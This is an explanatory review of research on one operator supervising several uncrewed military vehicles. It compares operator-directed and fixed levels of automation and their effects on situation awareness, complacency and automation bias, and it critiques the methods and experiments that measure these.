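# Situation awareness and complacency under flexible and fixed automation of uncrewed vehicles

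## Why might directing automation keep a supervisor more alert than watching it?

Armed forces would like one person to run several uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard) at once, usually on top of other duties. This is feasible only if automation takes over much of the flying, driving and searching, which has known drawbacks. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) list overreliance on the automation, a weaker grasp of the situation, and the loss of manual skills that operators need when the automation fails. Since the late 1990s, some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued that designers could reduce these problems by letting the operator decide during the mission which tasks to hand over. They expect her to stay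 more alert and know more about her vehicles than if she watched a system that someone else configured.

### One operator and three vehicles

Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, describe a mission in which a convoy is approaching a town. One operator uses two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to find a mined car on the route, clear it, and deal with enemy forces nearby. The vehicles can move, clear mines and aim largely by themselves. The operator watches how well they perform and takes over if they are about to delay or wreck the mission. An obstacle may block the road, a radio link may drop, or a robot may break down.

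A supervisor's job is supervisory control: setting goals for automated systems, watching them and stepping in when needed, rather than steering them directly. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided this job into five roles, which Chen and colleagues list in order: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. When a designer has done most of the planning and instructing in advance, the supervisor is left mostly with monitoring. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when others still hold them responsible for the outcome.

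The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, and the familiar scale has ten levels. Suppose that software searches the helicopter's video for mined cars and can send a robot to clear them. At level 1, the operator does everything herself. At level 4, the software suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if she approves. At level 6, she has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the software carries it out. At level 7, the software sends the robot and informs her afterwards, and at level 10 it does the whole task without involving her.

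A single number can't fully describe a system's level of automation, though. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) uses a model that gives separate levels to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Its example is the American missile-defence system THAAD, which has high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, so that a person keeps control of the action. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), the level rises when the operator can hand over a broader task, when the machine needs less approval, or when it controls more resources. "Clear the route" is therefore a higher level of automation than "drive to this checkpoint", even if the software asks permission in both cases.

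With fixed automation, the designer sets the level and it stays the same throughout the mission. For example, the software might always request approval for every car. With operator-directed automation, the operator sets the level during the mission. She might let the software dispatch the robot without her approval while she answers a radio call, then go back to making that decision herself. System-triggered automation changes its own level. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, the trigger can be a critical event in the mission, a drop in the operator's measured performance, a physiological signal, a model's prediction of when she will need help, or a combination of these.

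Most authors call the three arrangements static, adaptable and adaptive, but they do not always distinguish the last two. Freedy and colleagues, for example, call their interface "adaptive", although it is mainly meant to let the operator choose, with some adjustment by the system. This confusion matters when interpreting the experiments. Operators who set their own level have a choice that operators under fixed automation lack, but they also work with a level that changes, and they may end up using more or less automation. Any of these differences could affect how alert they are.

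### Separate ways to fail

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, three levels described by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. An operator can reach one level without reaching the next. In the convoy mission, she may fail to see that a ground robot has stopped. She may see it but not realise that it is on the only road the convoy can use. Or she may understand that but not foresee that the convoy will arrive before she can move the robot. An operator can also have poor awareness while being vigilant, as when the radio link drops and she cannot tell where the robot is.

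Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. Suppose the recognition software occasionally overlooks a mined car, and the operator stops looking at the video after half an hour without an error. She will then miss the next car that the software overlooks. She could still do well on a general test of situation awareness, because she may know where all three vehicles are and when the convoy is due. Someone who seldom checks a nearly perfect system and misses its one failure has not obviously been complacent, because such a system may warrant little checking.

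Automation bias is following wrong automated advice instead of checking the available evidence. For example, an operator might accept a street recommended by the route planner without opening her own map, which shows that the street is blocked. She can make this error even while watching the video closely. Experiments suggest that the error is common. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dietrich Manzey and others in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated fault-finding aid. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) distinguish errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, where they do nothing because the aid gave no prompt. To an observer, errors of omission look much like complacency.

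Reliance is how far an operator acts on what automation does or advises, rightly or wrongly. It can be too low, as when an operator distrusts good software and re-examines every image herself. She may have excellent awareness of the street but reach the obstacle too late to help the convoy.

Mode awareness, finally, is knowing which level or setting is currently active. For example, the operator switches the software to automatic dispatch during the radio call and forgets to switch it back. When the robot drives off, she sees it at once and knows where it is heading, but she is surprised because she thought the software would wait for her approval.

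### The case for delegation

Directing automation might keep a supervisor alert because, to choose what to hand over, she has to think about which vehicle is free, what it can do and where the plan might go wrong. That thinking would keep the vehicles' state in her mind, so she could compare it with the display and notice errors. Each step could fail. She might choose by habit with little thought, think hard when choosing but lose track five minutes later, or know what the vehicles are supposed to be doing but not look at the screen when one of them does something else.

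In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) observe that people rarely have as flexible a relationship with automation as they have with human subordinates. A manager can give an assistant a broad goal one day and minute instructions the next. Miller and Parasuraman argue that if operators could treat machines the same way, they would gain better situation awareness, more accurate use of automation, a more balanced workload, greater acceptance and better overall performance. To allow this, they redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to particular tasks, which the supervisor can rearrange. Their analogy with human organisations and their proposed design give reasons to expect better awareness, but experiments are needed to test whether it occurs.

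The design is a delegation interface, a control screen through which an operator hands tasks to automation in as much or as little detail as she wants. In its best-known form, which borrows from team sports, the operator calls up a "play", a named, prepared routine for one or more vehicles, and may adjust it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator selects a play called "Airfield Denial", which the software already represents as a flight in, an attack and a flight out, possibly with an attack on air defences as well. She must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can then have planning software complete the rest, or choose the aircraft, the formation and the waypoints herself. If she asks for something impossible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planning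 software reports the problem.

In theory, this kind of delegation demands a lot of the supervisor. Under Miller's requirements, she keeps overall responsibility for the result. She must also know what her subordinate cannot do, and either avoid asking for it or give closer instructions and oversight. This is the best support for the idea that choosing requires thought. An operator who must decide whether to trust the recognition software with the next street is at least prompted to consider what it is bad at, which an operator under fixed automation can go a whole shift without doing.

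Miller (2014) argues in *Trust and Delegation* that giving an instruction helps a supervisor later, when she is monitoring, because she knows what to expect and therefore what to look for. This explanation does not depend on effort or engagement. He compares the supervisor to a senior anaesthetist in charge of several subordinates, who reviews their plans at the outset, wants periodic updates, and lets only significant deviations interrupt her. In the convoy mission, an operator who has ordered a robot to wait at the checkpoint can see at a glance that something is wrong if it is moving. Without the order in mind, she would have to work out whether it should be moving.

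Miller also writes that detailed instructions take more time and effort, and that reviewing a plan with the subordinate takes longer still but increases the supervisor's understanding of what the subordinate will do. In the combat-aircraft prototype, however, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, and it's hard to see how making so few could oblige anyone to think deeply about several aircraft. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller holds that the supervisor's workload falls as she cedes more authority. If understanding grows with the detail of the instructions, and workload falls as more is handed over, then an operator who delegates to save time should gain the least awareness. The argument that directing automation keeps a supervisor alert therefore fits careful delegation much better than the quick delegation a busy operator will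 mostly use.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that Miller and Parasuraman recognised a related trade-off between unpredictable automation and operator workload. If the system decides when to change the level of automation, its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Letting the operator decide reduces the surprises but gives her an extra job. Miller and Parasuraman's preference for delegation assumes that a good interface can keep that job small. If it grew too large, it would cancel the benefit of handing tasks over.

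### Reasons to expect no benefit, or harm

Choosing what to automate takes attention away from other tasks. While an operator is deciding whether the helicopter should search on its own, she isn't watching the ground robots. Freedy and colleagues, who were developing a delegation interface, named increased or unbalanced workload and slow switching between tasks as the two problems to look out for. Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airliners, used the word "clumsy" for automation that adds work when people are already busy. A typical case is the flight computer that a crew must reprogram in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A delegation interface could also add work at a bad time, since a supervisor most wants to rearrange the work when she has least time to do it. *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*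 (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) starts from the fact that automation can increase workload and impair awareness, and there is no reason to assume that the controls for automation can't do the same.

An operator can misremember an automation level that changes. She is better placed if she changes it herself than if the system does, because she presumably knew about the change when she made it. But delegation also gives her more to remember. In Miller's 2005 account, the operator can give the automation a different degree of authority for each part of a task. On a simple flight to photograph a target, the automation might need her approval to launch the aircraft, choose the route without contacting her again, only recommend how to take the picture, and report on the last phase after completing it. Miller lists seven degrees of authority, from none to full, so four subtasks allow 2,401 possible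 patterns for this one flight. Nobody would use more than a handful of them, and defaults would help, but fixed automation has only one pattern, which the operator can learn before she starts.

The most serious objection concerns what happens after the supervisor chooses to delegate. Once she has handed the video search to the software, she is in the same position as an operator whose system was designed to automate it from the start. The software makes the same mistakes, and she has the same other tasks to do. People delegate partly so that they can stop attending to something. Miller describes delegation as a contract in which the subordinate escapes blame so long as it stays within its instructions, and such an arrangement could even encourage a supervisor to look away. On this view, her choice might make her more aware for a minute or two without affecting whether she catches an error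 half an hour later.

Operator-directed automation might also improve awareness for reasons other than the choice itself. An operator who can set the level of automation may do more of the work herself. If she then knows more about the street than a colleague with fixed, high automation, it is probably because she searched it herself. A designer could get the same result by fixing the automation at a lower level.

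### Complacency as a problem of attention

Which of these expectations is more reasonable depends on why people fail to check automation. Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a common explanation based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this reading, an operator can become complacent without being idle or gullible, because she has more to look at than she can manage and checks the task that seems to be running by itself less often.

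Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. They attribute complacency and bias to interactions among the person, the situation and the automation, rather than to attention alone, so the design of the interface could also matter.

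The account gives some support to both sides of the argument about delegation, but on balance it favours the sceptics. If neglect comes from competition between tasks, choosing the automation does not protect an operator from neglecting it once a radio call or a broken-down robot needs her attention. Delegating is itself a manual task, so it also competes for her attention while she does it. And since practice does not cure complacency, there is little reason to think that operators will become less complacent as they get used to a delegation interface.

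Delegation could still help by changing how tasks compete for the operator's attention. An operator who hands over route planning has more time to check the video, but that benefit would come from the amount of automation, so permanently automating route planning would provide it too. She could also take back the video search for a while, and she would not depend on the software for it during that time. Or the expectations that Miller describes might make each glance more informative, so that she catches more errors with the same number of looks. This last possibility is the most closely tied to the operator's own choice, and an experiment would have to isolate it to support the original claim.

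Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wrote in 2007 that early studies of delegation to several vehicles were encouraging, but that much more work was needed to learn whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, the question has to be settled under those conditions. Operators whose only task is to watch a single automated system should show little complacency whether or not they chose its level of automation, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing about delegation.

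## How do experiments measure awareness, complacency and reliance?

Experimenters can't observe a supervisor's awareness directly, so they infer it from what she can tell them or from what she notices and does. These methods do not always agree. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, but little evidence on how well most of them work. Complacency and reliance need their own measures.

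### Asking the operator

The best-supported method is to stop the simulation and ask the operator questions. In the convoy mission, the experimenter would freeze the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blank the operator's screens. He might then ask where the helicopter is, why a robot has stopped, and whether the robot will be off the road before the convoy arrives. These questions cover Endsley's three levels in order, and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulation's actual state.

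Endsley devised the standard version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Moens and colleagues describe a review of 152 studies in which researchers using SAGAT found the expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that followed the procedure closely. These figures are weaker evidence for SAGAT than they look, because Endsley also wrote the reviews they come from, and because finding an expected difference supports a tool only if the expectation was right.

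A freeze tests what the operator can recall with her screens blank. Someone supervising several vehicles may sensibly not memorize details she can look up on the display. She would do badly on the test even if she could normally find any of the answers in two seconds. The questions may also change what she does next, since an operator who has just answered a question about fuel will probably watch the fuel gauge.

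The choice of questions can bias a comparison between operator-directed and fixed automation. An operator who has sent a robot to a checkpoint can say where it is going even if she has not looked at the screen since. Asking about its destination would therefore favour operator-directed automation, while asking whether it has stopped would show whether she has kept watching.

Experimenters can instead measure awareness during the mission, with the displays still visible. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator gets one question at a time and can delay answering until she is ready. The experimenter records the speed and accuracy of her answer. A quick answer suggests that she knew the information or where to find it, so the method suits jobs in which the displays are always available. However, a slow answer doesn't necessarily indicate poor awareness, because she may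 have been busy on the radio.

Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload, which is a serious problem for testing delegation. If a form of delegation lightens the operator's workload, she will probably answer faster whether or not she knows more about her vehicles. SPAM's live questions also seem to disrupt the work more than SAGAT's freezes do. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload, while none of 11 found either effect for SAGAT.

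The easiest method is to ask operators afterwards to rate their own awareness, often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique questionnaire. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between these ratings and scores on factual questions, probably because operators can't take into account what they failed to notice. Their ratings tend to reflect their confidence, their workload and how well the mission went. Operators who choose their own automation may well feel more in control, so higher ratings from them are weak evidence that they knew more.

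Awareness scores are a poor guide to how well someone will do the job. Bakdash et al. (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means measured awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results varied so much that correlations anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60 were plausible. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive link. An experiment showing that delegation raises awareness would therefore not establish that supervisors catch more errors.

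### Noticing changes on a map

In change detection, the experimenter alters something on the display and sees whether the operator notices, without asking any questions. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, built this test into a simulation called Robotic NCO (for non-commissioned officer). In a baseline experiment without automated aids, 16 young adults each completed eight five-minute missions with one uncrewed aircraft and one uncrewed ground vehicle.

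Each participant had four tasks:

- **Identifying targets.** The aircraft flew a preset route over possible targets. The participant had six seconds to zoom in on each one and label it as enemy or unknown, after which it appeared as an icon on a map.
- **Guiding the ground vehicle.** The vehicle stopped seven times per mission, at places of interest or at obstacles, and a status bar flashed each time. It stayed there until the participant opened its camera view and told it to continue or take another route.
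- **Answering the radio.** The participant listened for her own call sign among 20 messages. She also answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a particular sector.
- **Detecting changes.** Eight times per mission, an icon that she had already identified jumped two grid squares on the map. She pressed the space bar if she noticed.

Half of the jumps happened while the status bar was flashing, and half while the participant was working on the aircraft's targets. Participants noticed 35.2% of the jumps during the aircraft task and 13.3% of those during a flash.

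A sudden movement normally catches the eye, but if something flashes elsewhere at the same moment, the viewer may look there first. By the time she looks back at the map, the icon is stationary in its new place. To notice the change, she has to remember where the icon was before, and people remember little of a display they have not studied. Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes "change blindness".

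The flash may not explain the whole difference, though. It also signaled that the ground vehicle needed attention, so the participant had to open another view and make a decision. The experiment can't separate the effect of the flash from the effect of switching tasks.

Other experiments on military maps found similar lapses. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Paula Durlach in which detection of changes in an icon's position fell from 79% to 37% when a closing window distracted participants. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, tested 18 students on a modified version of a map system the US Army was using in the field. The map never showed more than two icons, and participants with nothing else to do noticed every time one appeared or disappeared. When an icon changed colour, type or position just as they finished another task, they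 noticed only about half of the changes. A supervisor who opens and closes windows to instruct her vehicles could miss changes in the same way.

Scores also depend on how the experimenter treats false reports. Parasuraman and colleagues scored the proportion of jumps detected, so a participant who pressed the space bar freely could score well without noticing many jumps. Durlach and Chen subtracted false alarms from correct detections, then divided by the number of real changes plus false alarms. With their formula, someone who reports nine of ten changes and two that never happened scores 7/12, or about 0.58, instead of 0.9.

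Change detection tests at most perception, the first level of situation awareness. A participant can press the bar without knowing which icon moved or what the movement means for the mission. She can also miss the movement but learn where the enemy is by looking at the map ten seconds later.

In the baseline experiment, when the number of aircraft targets rose from 10 to 20, participants noticed fewer of the jumps that came without a flash (28.1% instead of 42.2%), but their answers to the radio questions did not get significantly worse. They averaged 2.67 right out of four, when guessing would give two, and a real difference could easily go undetected with so few questions. In the main experiment that followed, participants without automation got only about 30% right in the second half of their missions. Guessing would give 50%, so they may often have been too busy to answer at all.

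### Planted failures and the right amount of checking

Experimenters usually test for complacency by making the automation fail and recording whether and how quickly the operator notices. For example, the recognition software might miss a mined car that is plainly visible in the video. This measure is closer than any awareness score to what the convoy commander cares about.

Realistic tests contain few failures, because people grow complacent about automation that seldom fails. Many contain just one, because an operator who has caught one error will watch for the next. Each participant then provides only one yes-or-no result, which is whether they noticed the failure. Suppose that 5 of 12 operators with fixed automation (42%) notice it, and 9 of 12 who direct their own automation (75%) do. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.21, meaning that if the two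 arrangements were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

With groups this small, 11 of the 12 operators in the second group would have to notice the failure for the p-value to fall below 0.05. An experimenter would need roughly 40 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 42% and 75%. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

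A missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks as much as the automation warrants will miss some errors. Suppose the recognition software is so good, and the operator's other tasks so pressing, that her best policy is to check one image in four, chosen at random. She would then have a 75% chance of missing a single planted error, compared with 90% for a careless operator who checks one image in ten. In two groups of 12, about three of the sensible operators and one of the careless ones would catch the error, a difference far too small to tell the groups apart.

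How much an operator should check depends on how often the automation errs, how long an error stays visible, how serious a missed error would be, and what she neglects while she checks. It also depends on what she could have known. Someone who has seen the software get 200 images right has some reason to relax, even though the experimenter knows that the next one is wrong. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design, in a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. An operator who has no time to look at the video could be blamed in this way.

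A better test therefore measures the checking itself. An eye tracker records where the operator looks, how often and for how long, so it can show that she is checking less even if the automation never fails. But she can look straight at the video without noticing the mined car, and a long look may mean careful study or confusion. Moens and colleagues found ten studies that compared eye movements with answers to SAGAT or similar questions, and only four reported a significant correlation. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman consider eye tracking useful for evaluating how airline pilots monitor their instruments, but warn against relying on it alone.

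Some simulations hide each reading until the operator clicks on it. The experimenter can list the readings needed to verify a decision and count how many the operator opens before accepting it. This gives a clearer record than eye movements, and it covers every decision, not just the one that was wrong. However, the extra clicks may lead the operator to check less than she would with everything in view. The experimenter also can't identify complacency from either clicks or eye movements without working out how much checking the automation warrants.

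### Accepting right and wrong advice

If the automation makes recommendations and waits for a decision, experimenters can measure reliance by counting how often the operator accepts them. They need to count right and wrong recommendations separately, since an operator who rejects everything will never accept a wrong one. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each judged 200 recommendations about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, a quarter of them wrong. Repeated judgements like these give far more information about each person than a single planted failure. But people who meet an error every few minutes have good reason to stay suspicious, so their behaviour may reveal little about how they would treat automation that almost never fails.

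Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separately measures how well someone can tell right advice from wrong and how readily she rejects advice in general. In an invented example, two supervisors each review the same 100 automated plans, 20 of which are wrong. Supervisor A rejects 12 of the wrong plans and 4 of the right ones. Supervisor B rejects 16 of the wrong plans and 16 of the right ones.

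Let H be the proportion of wrong plans that a supervisor rejects, and F the proportion of right plans that she rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The two measures are:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An operator with a higher d′ is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and one with a higher c needs stronger evidence before rejecting a plan.

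| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans rejected (H) | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
| Right plans rejected (F) | 4 of 80 (0.05) | 16 of 80 (0.20) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 12 | 20 |

B lets through four bad plans to A's eight because she is more sceptical of every plan, but she is no better at telling good plans from bad. Her d′ is 0.2 lower than A's, a difference that could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.5 with 100 plans each. An experimenter who counted only the bad plans that got through would see B as the better performer.

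Which supervisor does the job better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. B accepts four fewer bad plans than A but rejects 12 more good ones, so she does better only if accepting a bad plan is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a good one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the best criterion for someone with A's sensitivity is about 0.73, because good plans outnumber bad ones by four to one. A's criterion is very close to that, at 0.70, so by that standard she is not relying on the automation too much, even though she accepts 40% of the bad plans.

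## What happens to awareness and error detection when the level of automation is fixed?

The argument for letting supervisors direct their own automation depends on the assumption that fixed automation makes them less alert. The classic evidence comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers worked at a simplified cockpit display rather than supervising uncrewed vehicles. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the automation missed a fault, and the volunteer had to notice it and step in.

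The automation missed faults at a constant rate for some volunteers and alternated between high and low reliability for others. The volunteers with constant reliability overlooked far more of the faults that the automation missed. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they noticed most of the faults, which is one reason researchers came to see complacency as a problem of divided attention.

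The experiment did not compare fixed and flexible automation, because all participants worked at a fixed level. The automation always had the same job, and only its failure rate varied. The result shows that people can become complacent under fixed automation, but can also stay alert if its record gives them reason to.

### Wrong advice on a simulated battlefield

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested how much harm an aid does when it is wrong. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes their experiment, which also had no vehicles. Participants used a map of enemy units, friendly battalions and artillery to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it.

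The experimenters compared four aids. An information aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the decision to the participant. The other three were decision aids. One ranked every pairing from best to worst, another showed the top three, and the last gave only the best. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the advice was right, all the aids made decisions more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the single recommendation helped most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with each of the three decision aids but not with the information aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) add in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the loss was greatest when the aid gave a specific recommendation.

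Parasuraman and his co-authors attribute the difference to the work left to the participant. Someone with the information aid must judge each pairing herself, so she is likely to notice a bad one. Someone given a ranking doesn't have to judge the pairings, and may never look at the distances used to rank them.

Wrong advice also did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because participants had less reason to doubt it. This doesn't mean that the less reliable aid was the better one. Suppose an aid is right a proportion r of the time, raises accuracy by B when it is right and lowers it by C when it is wrong. On average it changes accuracy by:

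rB − (1 − r)C

At 80% reliability, the aid does more good than harm if C is less than four times B. At 60%, C must be less than one and a half times B. A more reliable aid can therefore make each of its errors harder to catch and still leave the operator better off overall. The result changes if one wrong decision means shelling friendly troops, because the errors then matter much more than average performance.

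Other experiments showed the same pattern. In a 1990 air-defence study by Crocoll and Coury, an imperfect aid did more harm when it made a recommendation than when it only described the target's status. Manzey and his co-authors describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. Pilots did worse with an inaccurate aid than with no aid, and worse still if the aid also told them what to do. Many followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

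### Routing several aircraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied fixed levels of automation for uncrewed aircraft using a simulation called ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), which lets experimenters set the level of each task separately. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of these experiments. It does not give sample sizes or effect sizes for the routing experiments, so it is hard to judge how strong those results are.

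In the first experiment, participants planned routes for one or three aircraft at three levels of automation. The designers had meant high automation to save time, but participants took longest at that level because they checked the work of an aid they knew to be imperfect, which is the opposite of complacency. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that the interface should show the automation's reasons so that operators can check its work faster.

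A later experiment gave participants more to do and produced a different result. They assigned new targets to the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to reach them, with each task at either a low or a high level of automation. At the high level they seemed to grow complacent. For example, they missed a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. When the routing software was less reliable, participants did better at the low level, where they made more of the selections themselves.

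Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account would predict this change. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, so the extra work may not be the reason. The experiments do show that the same simulation, with broadly similar software, can lead supervisors to check a great deal or too little.

In ALOA, participants also finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation, either both low or both high, than when one was low and the other high. The amount of automation can't easily explain this, because each task was at the high level in one of the two similar combinations and one of the two mixed ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a heavier workload, participants again did better on several tasks when the levels were similar.

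Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode awareness. They report signs of mode errors. For instance, an operator who has just approved a finished assignment might wait for the software to produce a route that she is supposed to build herself. But mixed levels could also slow people who know which level is in force, because they have to keep switching between two ways of working. Asking participants which level applied would help separate the two explanations.

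Either way, the result raises a concern about delegation. Participants had trouble when two linked tasks worked differently, even though every level in these experiments was fixed. An operator who sets the level of each task herself can easily create such a mixture.

Designers still find mixed levels of automation attractive. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) designed ways for one person to supervise a group of uncrewed naval vessels. They first made two interfaces. In one, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the software generated tasks from the operator's goals and began carrying them out before the operator could intervene. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of increasing urgency, and did not prefer either one throughout.

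The designers then combined the two. The software now gathers and interprets information at a high level of automation, but it only proposes decisions and needs approval for dangerous actions. It can carry out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the vessels out of each other's way, without approval. Two more experts evaluated this version and favoured different levels of automation for different steps of a decision.

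This doesn't contradict the ALOA result. ALOA participants met different levels of automation on two consecutive tasks that both called for planning. The naval design mostly varies the level between stages, such as gathering information and acting on it, much as the missile-defence system THAAD does. It also separates dangerous actions from routine ones, a distinction operators may find easy to remember. Still, van Tuijn and her co-authors list mode confusion as a drawback and say they have not fully evaluated the claimed benefits. The opinions of four experts can't show whether supervisors would lose track of who is in control, whereas the ALOA experiments at least measured performance.

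### Two hours at one level

If fixed automation makes people complacent, they might rely on it more as they tire. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested this with 131 students, who each supervised four simulated aircraft in ALOA for two hours. The automation level stayed at management by consent (level 5 on the familiar scale) throughout, so the software recommended an answer and the participant had to approve or change it. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

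The students did two main tasks, 60 times each. In the easier one, they counted green diamonds among other shapes on a map. In the harder one, they decided whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph. Friendly tanks differed from enemy tanks only slightly, in their proportions and gun barrel length. The workload was deliberately light, with about two events a minute across all tasks.

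By the end, the students reported much less energy, motivation and alertness than at the start, a drop of about 1.3 standard deviations. Those with the less reliable software stayed fairly accurate on the tank task for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. They could see from the map that the aircraft were nearing the ends of their routes, so they may have made a final effort. The decline in accuracy was smaller with the more reliable software.

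The students agreed more often with the more reliable software. But on the tank task they agreed with it less as time went on, even when it was right 86.7% of the time. Wohleber had expected tired people to accept more recommendations to save effort. One explanation he and his co-authors offer is that evaluating a recommendation is itself a task, so tired students skipped it by ignoring the software and judging for themselves.

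Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a student who worked out every answer correctly without looking at the recommendation would still agree with the better software 86.7% of the time. Agreement could fall because students were catching more errors or because they were rejecting good advice. Here they seem to have been rejecting good advice, since catching more errors would have raised their accuracy above its starting level, which did not happen.

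Alertness declined during two hours of fixed automation, but the students ended up using reliable software too little rather than too much. The experiment had no group that worked without automation or chose its own level, so it can't show that fixed automation caused the fatigue. Light, repetitive work may tire people however the automation is arranged. Many other studies of multiple vehicles use missions of five to thirty minutes, which are too short to show a decline that begins after 45 minutes.

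### Four aircraft and several levels

Other researchers varied the level of automation for the whole job of supervising several aircraft. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control with management by consent and management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator vetoes it (level 6). Participants controlled up to four simulated aircraft. Awareness and performance were both best under management by consent. However, Cummings and Mitchell note in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up study found no difference.

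Cummings and Mitchell had run their own experiment, with a nearly opposite result for awareness. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) is the original report. Twelve participants each supervised four aircraft that flew themselves and attacked a list of targets within narrow time windows. The participants handled changes of plan, such as a new threat or a cancelled target, during one quiet mission with seven changes and one busy mission with 13.

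Each participant worked at one of four levels, with only three people at each:

- **Manual.** A table listed targets, deadlines and arrival times. The participant armed and fired the weapons.
- **Passive.** The same information appeared on a coloured timeline.
- **Active.** The timeline also highlighted periods when the participant was likely to be too busy, and suggested changes to the schedule.
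- **Super-active.** The software armed and fired the weapons itself, unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds.

Participants at the super-active level scored highest on understanding the current situation, but no better than the others on anticipating what would happen next. The higher scores look like evidence that high automation can raise awareness. Cummings and Mitchell attribute them to these participants having fewer actions to perform and so more time to observe.

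The awareness scores are not convincing, though. According to the 2005 report, participants' answers to questions during the mission did not agree with an observer-based rating, and the experimenters discarded them. Cummings and Mitchell later reported the same statistical results but described the scores as coming from the questions. If the 2005 report is correct, the scores reflect how participants handled their aircraft. One component was how long aircraft waited at targets because the participant had lost track of them, for example by forgetting to fire. At the super-active level the software did the firing, so a participant who had forgotten about an aircraft would often have escaped the penalty, and the automation could have improved her score without improving her awareness.

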